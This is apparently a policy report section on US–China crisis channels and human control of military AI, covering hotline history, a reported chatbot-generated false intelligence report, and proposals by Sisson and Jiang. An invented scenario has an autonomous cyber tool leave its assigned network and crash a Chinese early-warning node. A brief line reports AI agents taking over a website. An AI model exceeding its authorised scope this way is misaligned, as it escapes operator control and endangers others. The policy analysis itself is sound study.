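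None of the three cases is unacceptable by this definition. A crew can turn off the battery, and an officer can recall the swarm. The cyber agent isn't lethal in the ordinary sense, though a power cut at a hospital could kill people. So Beijing, too, could accept the weaker wordings without changing any weapons. A strict version of the first wording would be harder for Beijing to accept, because it would conflict with the self-directing air-defence software that some Chinese officers have proposed.

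The two policies are also unsuitable as a basis for a shared rule, for different reasons. The American directive sets out a procedure but leaves its central standard to the judgment of American officials. The Chinese paper's definition is so narrow that it covers hardly any weapon anyone would want to build. A rule limited to what both policies already forbid would cover only indiscriminate lethal weapons that nobody can switch off.

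### How much the understanding matters

The understanding could matter even if it changes no weapons. For two years, the only thing the two countries' presidents had affirmed about humans and machines in war concerned nuclear launch, which neither country was planning to automate. Both armed forces are adding AI to drones, missile defences and targeting software. If Trump and Xi have now discussed human involvement in the use of these systems, officials on both sides can raise the subject without first arguing that it belongs on the agenda. An American negotiator could ask He Lifeng what Xi understood by it, and He Lifeng couldn't easily dismiss a question about his own president's promise.

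Bessent also argued that the promise holds even as the two countries compete to build better AI. In the same interview he called Chinese models dangerous and said the United States must stay ahead, but he insisted that a rule on human involvement has "nothing to do with competition". His argument has some merit, since both Cold War rivals wanted their own leaders to decide on missile launches.

But the comparison is weaker for conventional forces, where much of the competition is about speed. A government can keep a person in the process and still give them less and less time to decide, and the race that Bessent wants to win creates the pressure to do so.

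The understanding has no text, no definitions and no means of verification. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it. Both could claim to comply already, so it's hard to say what would count as a violation. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told The Straits Times that summits were unlikely to bring any substantive change in US–China relations. His warning against "excessive illusions" was about the whole relationship, but it applies well to this understanding.

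A vague promise could even do harm unless it also makes accidental attacks rarer, because the more each side trusts the other's promise, the more deliberate an accident will look. If an American commander believed that China never lets software attack on its own, and a Chinese drone fired on his ship because of a programming fault, he would conclude that a Chinese officer had ordered it. Without the promise, he might at least have considered a malfunction. The same would hold for a Chinese commander facing an American drone.

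On present evidence, the sceptics have the better case. The understanding has usefully started discussion of the subject, but it hasn't yet limited anything, and Beijing may not think it agreed to the understanding at all.

A Chinese text that applies human control to military decisions in general would change this assessment most. One could come soon. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and the action plan they ordered in Shenzhen has to cover how the relationship will work. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times (2026) that working teams should now communicate more to put into practice the understandings the leaders reached in Beijing and Washington. The same teams could also define "major". If the action plan repeats only Xi's phrase about AI in general, Bessent's version will look more like his own interpretation.

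The other test is whether an armed force does anything differently. The Pentagon's research chief agreed in May that the rules on autonomous weapons needed updating, so a revision could show whether the Shenzhen understanding had any effect. A clause requiring a person to approve attacks on crewed ships, for example, would be a real limit. Frudd reports that in June Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability, judgment and skills as the military adopts AI. Neither has passed. Supporting them would be an easy way for the White House to show that it believes what Bessent said on television.

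The PLA publishes much less, so outsiders would have trouble seeing a change in its orders. Beijing could partly make up for this by telling Washington which of its systems may fire without a further human decision and asking for the same information in return. Neither side would have to reveal how its software works. A commander who knew that a type of drone could fire by itself would have better reason to suspect a fault when one fired.

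## US–China military hotlines and their record in crises

An officer who suspects that a foreign drone has malfunctioned needs a way to ask the other country's military. The American and Chinese armed forces set up their first standing channel in 1998 and have added several since. Most are meetings held once or twice a year, and the Pentagon has rarely got an answer within hours when it needed one.

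### The channels and their condition in late 2026

| Channel | Since | Level | Purpose | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maritime safety consultations | January 1998 | Generals and admirals once a year, working groups in between | Review encounters at sea and in the air | Active; met in May and November 2026 |
| Defence Policy Coordination Talks | Mid-2000s | A deputy assistant secretary and a major general | Discuss defence policy and plan contacts | Last known round in December 2025 |
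| Defence telephone link | 2008 | Defence ministers and other senior officials | Urgent or sensitive calls | Apparently still in place; no published record of calls |
| Crisis communication working group | October 2020 | A Pentagon director and a senior colonel | Work out how to communicate in a crisis | Fourth meeting in November 2026 |
| Theatre commanders | First known call in September 2024 | Four-star commanders | Reduce miscalculation between forces in the region | Met in Canada around 1 September 2026 |

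The two defence ministers signed the maritime agreement, which 聯合新聞網 describes as the first confidence-building measure between the two armed forces. The U.S. side brought officers from the Pacific fleet, the Pacific air forces and the Coast Guard to the May session in Honolulu (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2026). Participants compare past encounters with rules of behaviour the two countries adopted in 2014. This may make future encounters safer, but a captain can't call the group during one.

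The telephone link was meant for more urgent business, but it connects two offices that must both agree to a call before the defence ministers can talk. Robert Gates, then US defence secretary, made the first call in April 2008. Kurt Campbell, then Biden's coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that a hotline to China had rung for hours in an empty room.

The crisis working group is supposed to fix such problems. At its first meeting, by video on 28 and 29 October 2020, the two sides agreed they needed "mechanisms for timely communication during a crisis", according to a Pentagon release carried by Defense-Aerospace. Six years later, they were still discussing "additional channels" and ways to communicate quickly, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which reproduces the Pentagon's account. The Pentagon calls the group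 annual, but the Chinese defence ministry counted the November meeting as only the fourth, Xinhua reported.

An unnamed Chinese analyst quoted by World Journal thinks the working groups are too junior and the maritime consultations are suited only to tactical incidents, such as a close pass between two aircraft. In the analyst's view, none of these bodies could handle a crisis over Taiwan or one involving nuclear weapons.

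Talks between theatre commanders come closest to filling that gap. In September 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the region, spoke by video with the head of China's Southern Theater Command. In 2026 he met General Yang Zhibin of the Eastern Theater Command for the first time, according to Hai (2026) in the Global Times article *Taiwan region must understand signals from the China-US theater commanders' meeting*. Paparo and Yang would face each other in a war over Taiwan, but neither side has announced a permanent line between them. A senior fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute told Semafor that such a line would be a limited step, because Beijing vets everything the PLA says at any level.

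### After the defence ministers met in 2025

Pete Hegseth met China's defence minister, Admiral Dong Jun, in Kuala Lumpur on 31 October 2025, a day after the Trump–Xi summit in Busan. They spoke again late the next day, according to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*. Hegseth then said they should "set up military-to-military channels to deconflict and deescalate any problems that arise". The Standard's *US seeks to reboot military channels with China after Trump Xi meet* pointed out that such channels had existed for years. Hegseth did not specify what would be new.

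The existing bodies did become busier. Reuters reported that the maritime group met in Hawaii that November, although it had already resumed meeting in April 2025, before the ministers talked. At the policy talks in December, Deputy Assistant Secretary Alvaro Smith told Major General Ye Jiang that Washington wanted "a wider range" of military communications, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025). Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026) noted that in May 2026 Hegseth became the first Pentagon chief to accompany a president to Beijing since the two countries normalised relations in the 1970s.

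The most concrete plan is the memorandum on crisis communication and prevention. After Xi's visit to Washington in September, China announced that the two militaries would sign it "as soon as possible", Xinhua reported. The American statements on the summit did not mention it, according to Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito*. World Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that disagreements between the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department over what the memorandum should cover have slowed it, while Beijing seems ready to conclude it. In early December, The Korea Times mentioned no signing.

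A year after Hegseth's announcement, the two forces talk more often, but there is no public sign of a new line. A visit to China by Hegseth and Paparo could change that. International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Chief and US Pacific Command Head Reportedly Preparing* (2026) reports that Stephen Orlins, then president of the National Committee on United States-China Relations, said in November that both men might go soon, but that neither government confirmed it.

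### The collision of April 2001

Shortly after nine in the morning on 1 April 2001, a Chinese J-8 fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 110 kilometres from Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot, Wang Wei, died. The EP-3, with 24 people on board, made an emergency landing at Lingshui military airfield on the island. Its crew said they had sent distress calls and heard no answer. Beijing complained that the plane had landed without permission.

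The American embassy spent the day trying to reach the foreign ministry and the PLA. The ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who had commanded US forces in the Pacific and knew senior Chinese officers personally, but these connections did not help. He did not get a meeting with a Chinese official until that evening, about twelve hours after the collision, and the official blamed the American crew. American diplomats did not see the crew until 3 April.

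The usual explanation for the silence is that nobody in Beijing wanted to speak before the leaders had settled on an account of what had happened. The leaders relied on local officers, who had reason to blame the Americans. By the time the two governments talked, China had a public position to defend, and the two sides were arguing about who should apologise. On 11 April Prueher delivered a letter saying that Washington was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the landing without permission. China released the crew the next day and returned the aircraft, disassembled, in July.

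The maritime agreement, then three years old, provided for consultations but had no emergency procedure, and its members did not meet to discuss the collision until September. The defence ministers did not yet have a telephone link. A link might have let Washington explain in the first hour that a damaged plane was landing because it had no alternative. It probably wouldn't have settled the dispute over American surveillance flights near China, which both sides considered a matter of principle.

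### The suspension of August 2022

Nancy Pelosi landed in Taipei on the evening of 2 August 2022. China began large military exercises around Taiwan on 4 August and fired ballistic missiles into the surrounding waters. On 5 August its foreign ministry cancelled planned talks between theatre commanders, the policy coordination talks and the maritime consultations.

Unnamed officials told the American press at the time that Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had tried to reach their Chinese counterparts that week without success. Beijing had announced that it was cutting contact to punish Washington for the visit, so slow decision-making explains little in this case. The announced cuts did not include the telephone link, so American officials could still request a call, but the link was of little use if Chinese officials refused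 to talk.

It is hard to tell how much danger the suspension caused. The Pentagon said a Chinese fighter flew within about six metres of an American surveillance plane over the South China Sea in December 2022. In June 2023 a Chinese warship cut across the path of an American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait at about 140 metres. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, but that period began almost a year before Pelosi's visit, so the suspension can't explain all of them. The intercepts declined after the San Francisco summit restored military talks, but better relations may have caused both.

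The restoration was slow. Austin and Dong met in Singapore at the end of May 2024, the first high-level meeting since the summit six months earlier, according to DW's *US, China seek guardrails as Taiwan tensions persist*.

### The refused call of February 2023

An American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon off South Carolina at 2:39 p.m. on 4 February 2023, after it had crossed the United States. US defence secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, when it was about 3:40 a.m. in Beijing. China declined, and the Pentagon made this public three days later. On 9 February the Chinese defence ministry said it had refused the call because the shooting had not created a "proper atmosphere" for dialogue between the two militaries.

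China's defence minister would not talk to the Americans, but its diplomats continued to. Before the airship was shot down, China's foreign ministry had expressed regret that what it called a civilian airship had strayed off course.

Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University cites this episode as a reason to doubt the hotline's value, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. She argues that junior officers can't take the initiative and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the United States until top leaders decide how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

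Freeman's explanation fits 2001 very well but the balloon incident less well, because after five days the Chinese leadership had evidently decided not to talk. Austin did not hold a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister until April 2024. The two sides can reduce delays by agreeing in advance on a few kinds of message that need no approval, but a refusal to talk as a form of protest is harder to address by redesigning the line.

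### Two views of an open line

American officials see a hotline as a safety measure that matters most when relations are bad. At a reception at the Chinese embassy in July 2026, Smith said of military communication, "we want this communication to endure, regardless of broader strategic dynamics". The speech, published by the U.S. Department of War as *DASW Smith Remarks On U.S.-China Defense Relations at the PRC Embassy*, refers twice to a "once-broken" military channel that the two sides are repairing. Colby, Hegseth and their predecessors under Biden have said much the same.

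Chinese officials tend to see military contact as part of the political relationship. The clearest official example is the February 2023 statement, which made a "proper atmosphere" a condition for talking. Defence ministry spokesman Chen Xi was much friendlier on 13 November 2026, but he also tied communication to carrying out what the two presidents had agreed and to "properly" managing differences. The pattern of contacts fits this view. Military communication often follows the course of the wider relationship, according to *Don't Blink*, a survey of the channels by the Washington think tank CSIS.

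Beijing does not object to hotlines in principle. USIP (2023) reported that in June 2023 Li Shangfu, Wei's successor, and his Singaporean counterpart oversaw an agreement on a secure telephone link, at a time when Li was refusing a formal meeting with Austin because of American sanctions on Li. China and Russia have also had a formal agreement since 2009 to notify each other of missile launches. China has made such arrangements more readily with governments it has good relations with, although it is least likely to need them with those governments.

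China's other objection is that rules for safe encounters make American operations off its coast less risky and more normal. American ships and aircraft regularly operate close to China, while Chinese forces rarely came near the United States until recently. American officials say their Chinese counterparts have compared such rules to seat belts for a speeding driver. In Singapore in 2023, Li said the best way to avoid accidents was for foreign warships and fighters to stay away from other countries' territory. In its statement after the May 2026 maritime talks, the Chinese military supported communication but condemned "close-in reconnaissance" and actions carried out "under the pretext of freedom of navigation", according to Anadolu.

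A pilot who knows that the other side will keep its distance can fly closer with less fear. But American surveillance flights continued throughout the periods when China refused to talk, so withholding contact has not stopped them. It has mainly left crews on both sides with less protection against mistakes. Chinese forces now also sail and fly farther from home, including near Alaska and Guam, so Beijing has a growing interest in predictable behaviour.

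The United States, too, has at times gone against its own view by using military contact to express displeasure. After the 2001 collision, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld restricted military contacts with China and had officials review them case by case. He cut visits and exchanges, which are less important in an emergency than a telephone line.

Some Chinese writers now argue for keeping the lines open. Hai writes that communication "is not compromise, much less a concession", and that differences over Taiwan make it more necessary. At the three-way summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for open dialogue channels at all levels and for crisis communication and prevention mechanisms, Global Times reported. The two governments have even reversed roles on the memorandum, with Beijing appearing eager while Washington hesitates. Beijing may have changed its mind about contact, or it may still treat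 contact as a reward for good relations and be offering more of it in a year when the presidents have met three times. Only a serious quarrel would show which explanation is right.

### What made the Soviet lines work

During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The next year, the two governments opened a hotline that used teleprinters, machines that send typed text. Each side wrote in its own language and the receiver translated. Text was slower than speech, but it left a record and lowered the risk of an angry or misheard remark.

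War on the Rocks reports that Washington used the US–Soviet hotline to prevent miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. On 8 June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship. American carriers sent aircraft towards it while Soviet ships were watching. Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why the planes were in the air. The message asked for no concession, and Moscow could find it useful without agreeing with American policy.

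Operators on both sides tested the line every hour so they could find faults before a crisis. The Americans sent passages from literature and other harmless texts. Translators and technicians were on duty around the clock, so a message always reached a person. How quickly it reached the leader depended on his staff, but either side could send a message without the other first agreeing to a call.

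The US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 set rules for ships and aircraft, including a ban on simulated attacks on the other side's vessels, and gave captains signals for announcing their intentions. Naval officers from both countries met every year to review incidents, mostly out of public view. The meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and through much of the hostility that followed. The US–China maritime agreement provided for similar meetings but initially had no comparable rules, and the rules the two countries adopted in 2014 are voluntary.

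The politics also differed. The American and Soviet navies harassed each other in the Mediterranean, the Sea of Japan and elsewhere, so each could expect the other's restraint to protect its own sailors. China has had less reason to see mutual restraint as an equal bargain, since most of its encounters with American forces take place near its own coast.

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in the US State Department and the other in the Soviet defence ministry. Their staff handle routine notices, such as an upcoming missile launch, in agreed formats, so an officer can quickly find the time, place and type of event and pass the notice on without a political decision. In 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the system to cyber incidents. According to War on the Rocks, Barack Obama used the hotline on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir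 Putin about interference in the American election. The interference was deliberate, so Obama could use the line to protest but had no misunderstanding to clear up.

Routine use, staffed desks and agreed formats reduce the number of decisions people must make during a crisis. They would help with the problem Freeman describes, because a Chinese duty officer could receive a standard notice without negotiating with an American. They would help less if the leadership chose silence, but the information would still arrive. Austin's request in 2023 needed a minister's consent, but a duty officer could have read a written notice without it, and so learned that the United States had shot down an unmanned balloon and planned no further action.

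China has given the United States this kind of notice at least once, in September 2024, before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific. The Pentagon publicly welcomed the notice. No permanent agreement was in place, so Beijing could decide differently next time. The memorandum under negotiation could make such notices routine, with a desk on each side to receive them. Both governments might find this easier to accept than a promise that a defence minister will always answer the phone.

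## What an AI incident channel would change in a military crisis

CNN reported that an AI error nearly led American troops to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026. The two governments had no incident channel at the time, and one probably would not have helped.

### The false report during the war with Iran

CNN broke the story on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article described an intelligence report, circulated across the US military during the war, that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces made plans to intercept the ship.

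The Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026) summarised CNN's explanation of the mistake. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot that combined public information with secret signals intelligence, and the chatbot misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, a format that officers trust, and distributed it. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely and learned how the analyst had produced it.

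| Claim | Support in CNN's story |
| --- | --- |
| US forces planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and one other source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |
| What the ship was really carrying | Unknown |
| Whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product | Unknown |

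All of these sources are anonymous, and nobody has published the intelligence report. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) and other later articles retell CNN's account, so they don't count as confirmation. War on the Rocks repeats one source's remark when it describes a report that nearly started a war. A defence department official neither confirmed nor denied the episode in a reply to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*.

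Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. Their letter identifies Special Operations Command Pacific as the unit that distributed the report, but it cites the press for the story and refers only to a "potential" AI error. Warner and Reed are the top Democrats on the Senate intelligence and armed services committees, and they would probably not have written the letter if they knew the story was false, but this is only weak support for it.

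The false report and the cancelled interception probably happened, since four people described the plan and the Pentagon did not deny it when given the chance. The claim about a war is one person's opinion. In 1993 Washington wrongly accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces shadowed the ship for weeks, and inspectors in Saudi Arabia found nothing. Beijing was furious, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, particularly if the Chinese crew had resisted. Still, the *Yinhe* case shows that a false accusation against a ship can lead to nothing worse than a diplomatic quarrel, and that intelligence agencies made this kind of mistake long before chatbots existed.

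An incident channel would not have caught the error. American officials believed the report until they checked it, so they had nothing to warn Beijing about. They could have asked Beijing what the ship was carrying, but they would have expected a lie, and the question would have given the crew time to dump the cargo. The case also falls outside both likely definitions of an incident, because no AI agent broke into a network and nothing was damaged. A channel could have helped if troops had already boarded, because Washington could have told Beijing within the hour that the boarding was based on a false report, though that would have meant admitting a humiliating mistake.

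Chinese analysts drew much the same lesson in Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation on AI*. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, called for the established practice of checking information against several sources. Shen Yi of Fudan University wanted the two countries to set up ways to keep technical failures from becoming security crises, without sharing algorithms or military models. Tian's proposal fits this case better, because ordinary checking stopped the operation. No official Chinese response is publicly known.

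### An invented crisis during a Taiwan exercise

A channel would matter more if an American AI tool had already done damage in China. The following crisis and all its times are invented.

The PLA is holding a large exercise around Taiwan. At 2 p.m. in Beijing, which is 1 a.m. in Washington, an American military unit's automated cyber tool is mapping a Chinese logistics network to learn which ships are loading ammunition. Its operators have set it to copy files without disrupting anything. The tool follows a maintenance connection into an early-warning node, a computer centre that merges coastal radar data, and its scanning crashes the node.

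The node serves air defence but also supports China's missile warning. Chinese officers lose sight of part of the sky while an American carrier is nearby, and within minutes their technicians find foreign code. The theatre commander believes he has 30 minutes to advise the Central Military Commission. He can wait, or propose that mobile missile launchers leave their bases and that Chinese units attack American satellite links.

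| Minute | No channel | Treasury-run channel | Military channel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The node fails | The node fails | The node fails |
| 8 | US operators see that the tool has left its assigned network | Same | Same |
| 12 | They shut it down | Same | Same |
| 16 | Their commander alerts the Pentagon | Their commander alerts the Pentagon | Their commander releases a notice with wording approved in advance |
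| 20 | The Pentagon requests a call with the Chinese defence ministry | The Pentagon asks the White House what it may tell the Treasury | A PLA duty officer has the notice in Chinese |
| 27 | No answer | The Treasury's duty officer knows that something has happened, but not what | Chinese technicians confirm that the tool has stopped |
| 30 | China disperses launchers and prepares a cyberattack | Same as with no channel | China keeps its launchers in place and demands an explanation |
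| 48 | US satellites see the launchers moving | The White House approves a message | The two sides discuss the cause |
| 65 | US bombers go on alert | The message reaches the PLA through He Lifeng's office | The node is working again |

Without a channel, the crisis gets worse after minute 30 because few Americans know about the tool. Analysts looking at the satellite pictures see China preparing missiles for no apparent reason. They are right about the launchers but misread the motive. Similarly, the Chinese commander correctly identifies the code as foreign but is wrong about who chose the target.

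The Treasury is slow here mainly because its duty officer has no clearance for a secret cyber operation, so someone must first decide what he may know. On the Chinese side, a vice premier's office has to pass the message to the armed forces, which it does not command. The message arrives too late for the first decision, but at minute 72, once technicians have checked it, the Chinese commander could still recall the launchers and cancel the cyberattack. That would be harder than not moving the launchers in the first place, because American bombers are on alert by then.

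The military channel succeeds in this example only because someone wrote and approved the notice before the crisis. If the American commander had to clear the wording with the Pentagon and the White House, he might need as long as the Treasury did. The PLA duty officer also needs permission to accept the notice and pass it on, and Chinese officers have been reluctant to act without orders in past crises. Without both permissions, a military line would have little advantage over a civilian one.

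### The time a warning needs

A warning can influence a decision only if it meets this condition:

time to detect + time to authorise + time to send + time to verify < receiver's time to decide

In the hypothetical crisis, the Chinese commander has 30 minutes. The military channel takes 27 minutes (8 + 8 + 4 + 7), and the Treasury channel takes 72 (8 + 40 + 17 + 7). Authorisation accounts for 32 of the 45 extra minutes, so a faster telephone would achieve little. The other 13 come from sending, which includes translation and the route through each government.

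The military channel succeeds with only 3 minutes to spare, so it would have failed too if the American operators had noticed the problem at minute 12 instead of minute 8. No channel can shorten detection, which may be the longest step. When OpenAI's agents took over a German website in spring 2026, the public didn't learn of it until September. A military unit should notice sooner, especially if it gets an alert when the tool leaves its assigned network. It would be better still if the tool stopped automatically at that point.

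The two governments can also lengthen the time commanders can wait before retaliating. China could build backup sensors without any agreement with Washington, so that its commanders would lose less information if they lost one node and could wait longer. The government receiving a message could also promise to delay retaliation, although a commander who suspected an attack would be taking a risk by keeping that promise.

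An incident channel could not stop machine-speed escalation, which would be over before duty officers could exchange a message. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University describes one such case, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. One country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Preventing this requires limits in the software, such as a setting that lets a defensive program block traffic on its own network but not strike back at a foreign one. The channel would become useful again once people were deciding what to do next.

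### What a warning is worth

Even a message that arrives on time may be a lie. Bayes' rule, a formula for revising an estimate with new evidence, shows how much the Chinese commander should trust it.

Suppose that before he hears anything, he puts the chance of a deliberate attack at 30% and the chance of an accident at 70%. Suppose also that Washington would send a message meaning "this was an accident" after 80% of real accidents. After a deliberate attack, it would send the same message 40% of the time, as a trick. The chance of an attack, given that the message has arrived, is then

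(0.4 × 0.3) / (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 18%.

It may be easier to imagine 100 such crises, of which 30 are attacks and 70 are accidents.

| What the commander sees | Attacks | Accidents | Chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No channel exists | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| A message arrives | 12 | 56 | About 18% |
| The channel stays silent | 18 | 14 | About 56% |
| A message arrives, and attackers always send one | 30 | 56 | About 35% |

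The message helps because an accident is twice as likely as an attack to produce it. If the two were equally likely to produce it, the commander's estimate of the chance of an attack would stay at 30%. During a Taiwan exercise he might begin at 60%, and the same message would then bring him down only to about 43%, which may still be too high for him to wait.

In the last row, the message slightly raises the estimated probability of an attack, because attackers always send it, while the victims of an accident are sometimes asleep, confused or forbidden to speak. No officer would treat silence as proof of an accident, as these numbers imply he should. He would more likely suspect that someone had cut the line. But the row does show what would happen to a channel that worked well for a few years. Once an attacker learned that the message calmed the other side, it would have a reason to send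 it every time, and the message would stop working.

The sender can avoid this problem by adding something that is hard to fake. In the invented crisis, the Americans could tell the Chinese technicians how to remove the tool and restart the node. An attacker who wanted China blind during a strike would have to help China see again to make the lie convincing. If a message with a working repair followed 60% of accidents but only 5% of attacks, its arrival would lower the estimated chance of an attack from 30% to about 3%. However, the repair instructions would reveal how the tool got in. American cyber units would hate to disclose that, although Chinese technicians already have the code and would probably work it out within days.

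All these percentages are assumptions, and no commander could calculate them under pressure. They are useful mainly for comparing channel designs. A good design should make it nearly certain that a government will send an honest message after an accident, and it should deter false messages.

### How an unanswered channel can do harm

A channel would lead the commander to expect a message from Washington after an accident, so silence would raise his estimate that the incident was deliberate from 30% to about 56%. Without a channel, silence would leave his estimate at 30%. Whether the increase does harm depends on how high his estimate must be before he strikes back.

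Suppose he would strike back only if he thought an attack more likely than not. Without the channel, he puts the chance of an attack at 30% in all 100 crises and never strikes back. With the channel, he strikes back in the 32 silent ones. He answers 18 real attacks that he would otherwise have let pass, but he also retaliates needlessly for 14 accidents. For anyone whose main aim is to avoid an accidental war, the channel has made things worse.

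A more nervous commander might strike back whenever he puts the chance of a deliberate attack above 25%. Without a channel, he would retaliate in all 100 crises, including the 70 accidents. With one, he would retaliate only in the 32 crises where no message came, and 56 accidents would no longer draw retaliation. The channel is therefore dangerous with a patient commander but valuable with a nervous one, and Washington can't be sure which kind it is dealing with.

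Greater reliability helps in both cases. If the Americans sent a message after 98% of accidents, only one or two accidents in 100 crises would be followed by silence. Silence would then imply an even higher chance of an attack, about 93%, but it would seldom mislead anyone. An emergency line that nobody staffs at night is therefore less useful and also leads the other side to expect messages that the sender will regularly fail to send.

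If Washington sends a warning and gets no reply, American officers may conclude that Beijing has chosen to escalate, even though Chinese officials may still be waiting for instructions. An automatic receipt would remove some of this ambiguity by confirming that the message arrived, without committing the receiver to anything else.

War on the Rocks takes the more favourable view that well-designed crisis communication often improves on the status quo. That is fair for a channel that both sides use routinely, but less obviously right for the present one, which appears to exist mostly as a line in two summit announcements.

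### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao each published proposals for keeping AI accidents from turning into wars. Both take part in the unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University. Jiang and Ding Yi wrote the Chinese article that accused Washington of bringing AI into its nuclear forces to preserve its dominance. Jiang wants China to build up its forces but still sees a use for limits on both sides. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, The Straits Times reported.

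#### Human authority over cyberattacks on nuclear command

Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and control or on strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes similar red lines that would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Both go further than the Lima statement, which does not cover cyberattacks. But as Reuters describes them, neither proposal forbids an attack that a person has ordered.

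Chinese technicians who find American code in a warning node can't be sure whether an officer sent it there or the tool got in on its own, because the traces may be identical. Beijing would therefore rarely be able to show that Washington had broken the rule.

The rule would mainly change practice inside the country that sends the tool. An American unit that had to obey it would need software that stops at the edge of an approved network, and a record of who approved what. Such records could later support a claim that an intrusion was an accident. The rule would also prevent some accidents. If it cut the accidents in the earlier example from 70 to 20 and left the 30 attacks unchanged, 60% of intrusions would be attacks, up from 30%, and victims would have more reason to assume that an intrusion was deliberate. But there would be 50 crises instead of 100, which I think would be better overall.

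#### Protected infrastructure

Jiang also proposes protecting critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. The need for secrecy is an obstacle, because a list of protected sites would help an attacker choose targets, and neither military would tell the other which computer centres feed its nuclear warning network. Both governments also have military reasons to get into such systems. In 2024 American agencies accused Chinese state hackers of hiding in US energy, water and transport networks in preparation for a conflict. Beijing has complained about reported Pentagon plans to search China's power grids for weaknesses.

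The two sides could list categories of protected systems without giving addresses. Everyone knows that hospitals and banks exist, so a rule against disrupting them reveals no secrets. This works less well for the warning node in the invented crisis, which looks from outside like any other military computer centre. China could tell Washington after an intrusion that the node was protected, but Washington couldn't check the claim, and Beijing would be tempted to make it about anything it wanted left alone. Civilian categories therefore look much more achievable than nuclear ones, although an error in a nuclear network would be more dangerous.

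#### A shared definition of human control

Jiang wants the two governments to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, so that they can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. In the invented crisis, for example, an American officer approved the operation and could switch off the tool, so Washington could say a human was in control throughout. Beijing could reply that no human chose the warning node.

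A common definition, like the Shenzhen understanding, might give false reassurance if the two governments agreed on a sentence but still trained their officers differently. The risk is greatest if the definition is general. A safer definition would consist of questions an officer can answer: whether a person approved the particular network or target, whether that person knew what it was connected to, and whether anyone could have stopped the system before it did damage. The American tool would fail on the first question, whatever Washington called its procedures.

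The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has laid groundwork for shared definitions. It has held 14 rounds, and each side has issued three reports on AI terms, according to Xiao and colleagues. Officials would still have to adopt the definitions. The arms control department of China's foreign ministry has formal responsibility for AI, while Washington divides the subject among several agencies, The Straits Times reported. It is therefore unclear which American office would negotiate a definition that the Pentagon would then follow.

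#### A military hotline for AI incidents

Jiang's fourth proposal is a dedicated line between the two armed forces. As The Straits Times describes it, a government whose AI had done something strange could use the line to say that it was a mistake, that nobody had ordered it, or that officials were still looking into the cause. The last message is the most practical because a government can send it within minutes, before it knows the cause. In the invented crisis, the Americans could have sent it at minute 8, as soon as they saw that the tool was in the wrong place.

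An attacker could also send a holding message, to gain half an hour in which the victim does nothing. The message therefore deserves little trust on its own, and a commander could reasonably prepare defences while waiting. The sender could make it more credible by promising something the receiver can observe, such as an end to all activity in the network by a stated minute, and by following up with the repair. Repeated use would also help, because a government that had sent 20 honest notices about minor faults would damage its reputation by lying in the 21st. It might still decide that a war over Taiwan was worth that damage.

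### Rules for incidents between autonomous systems

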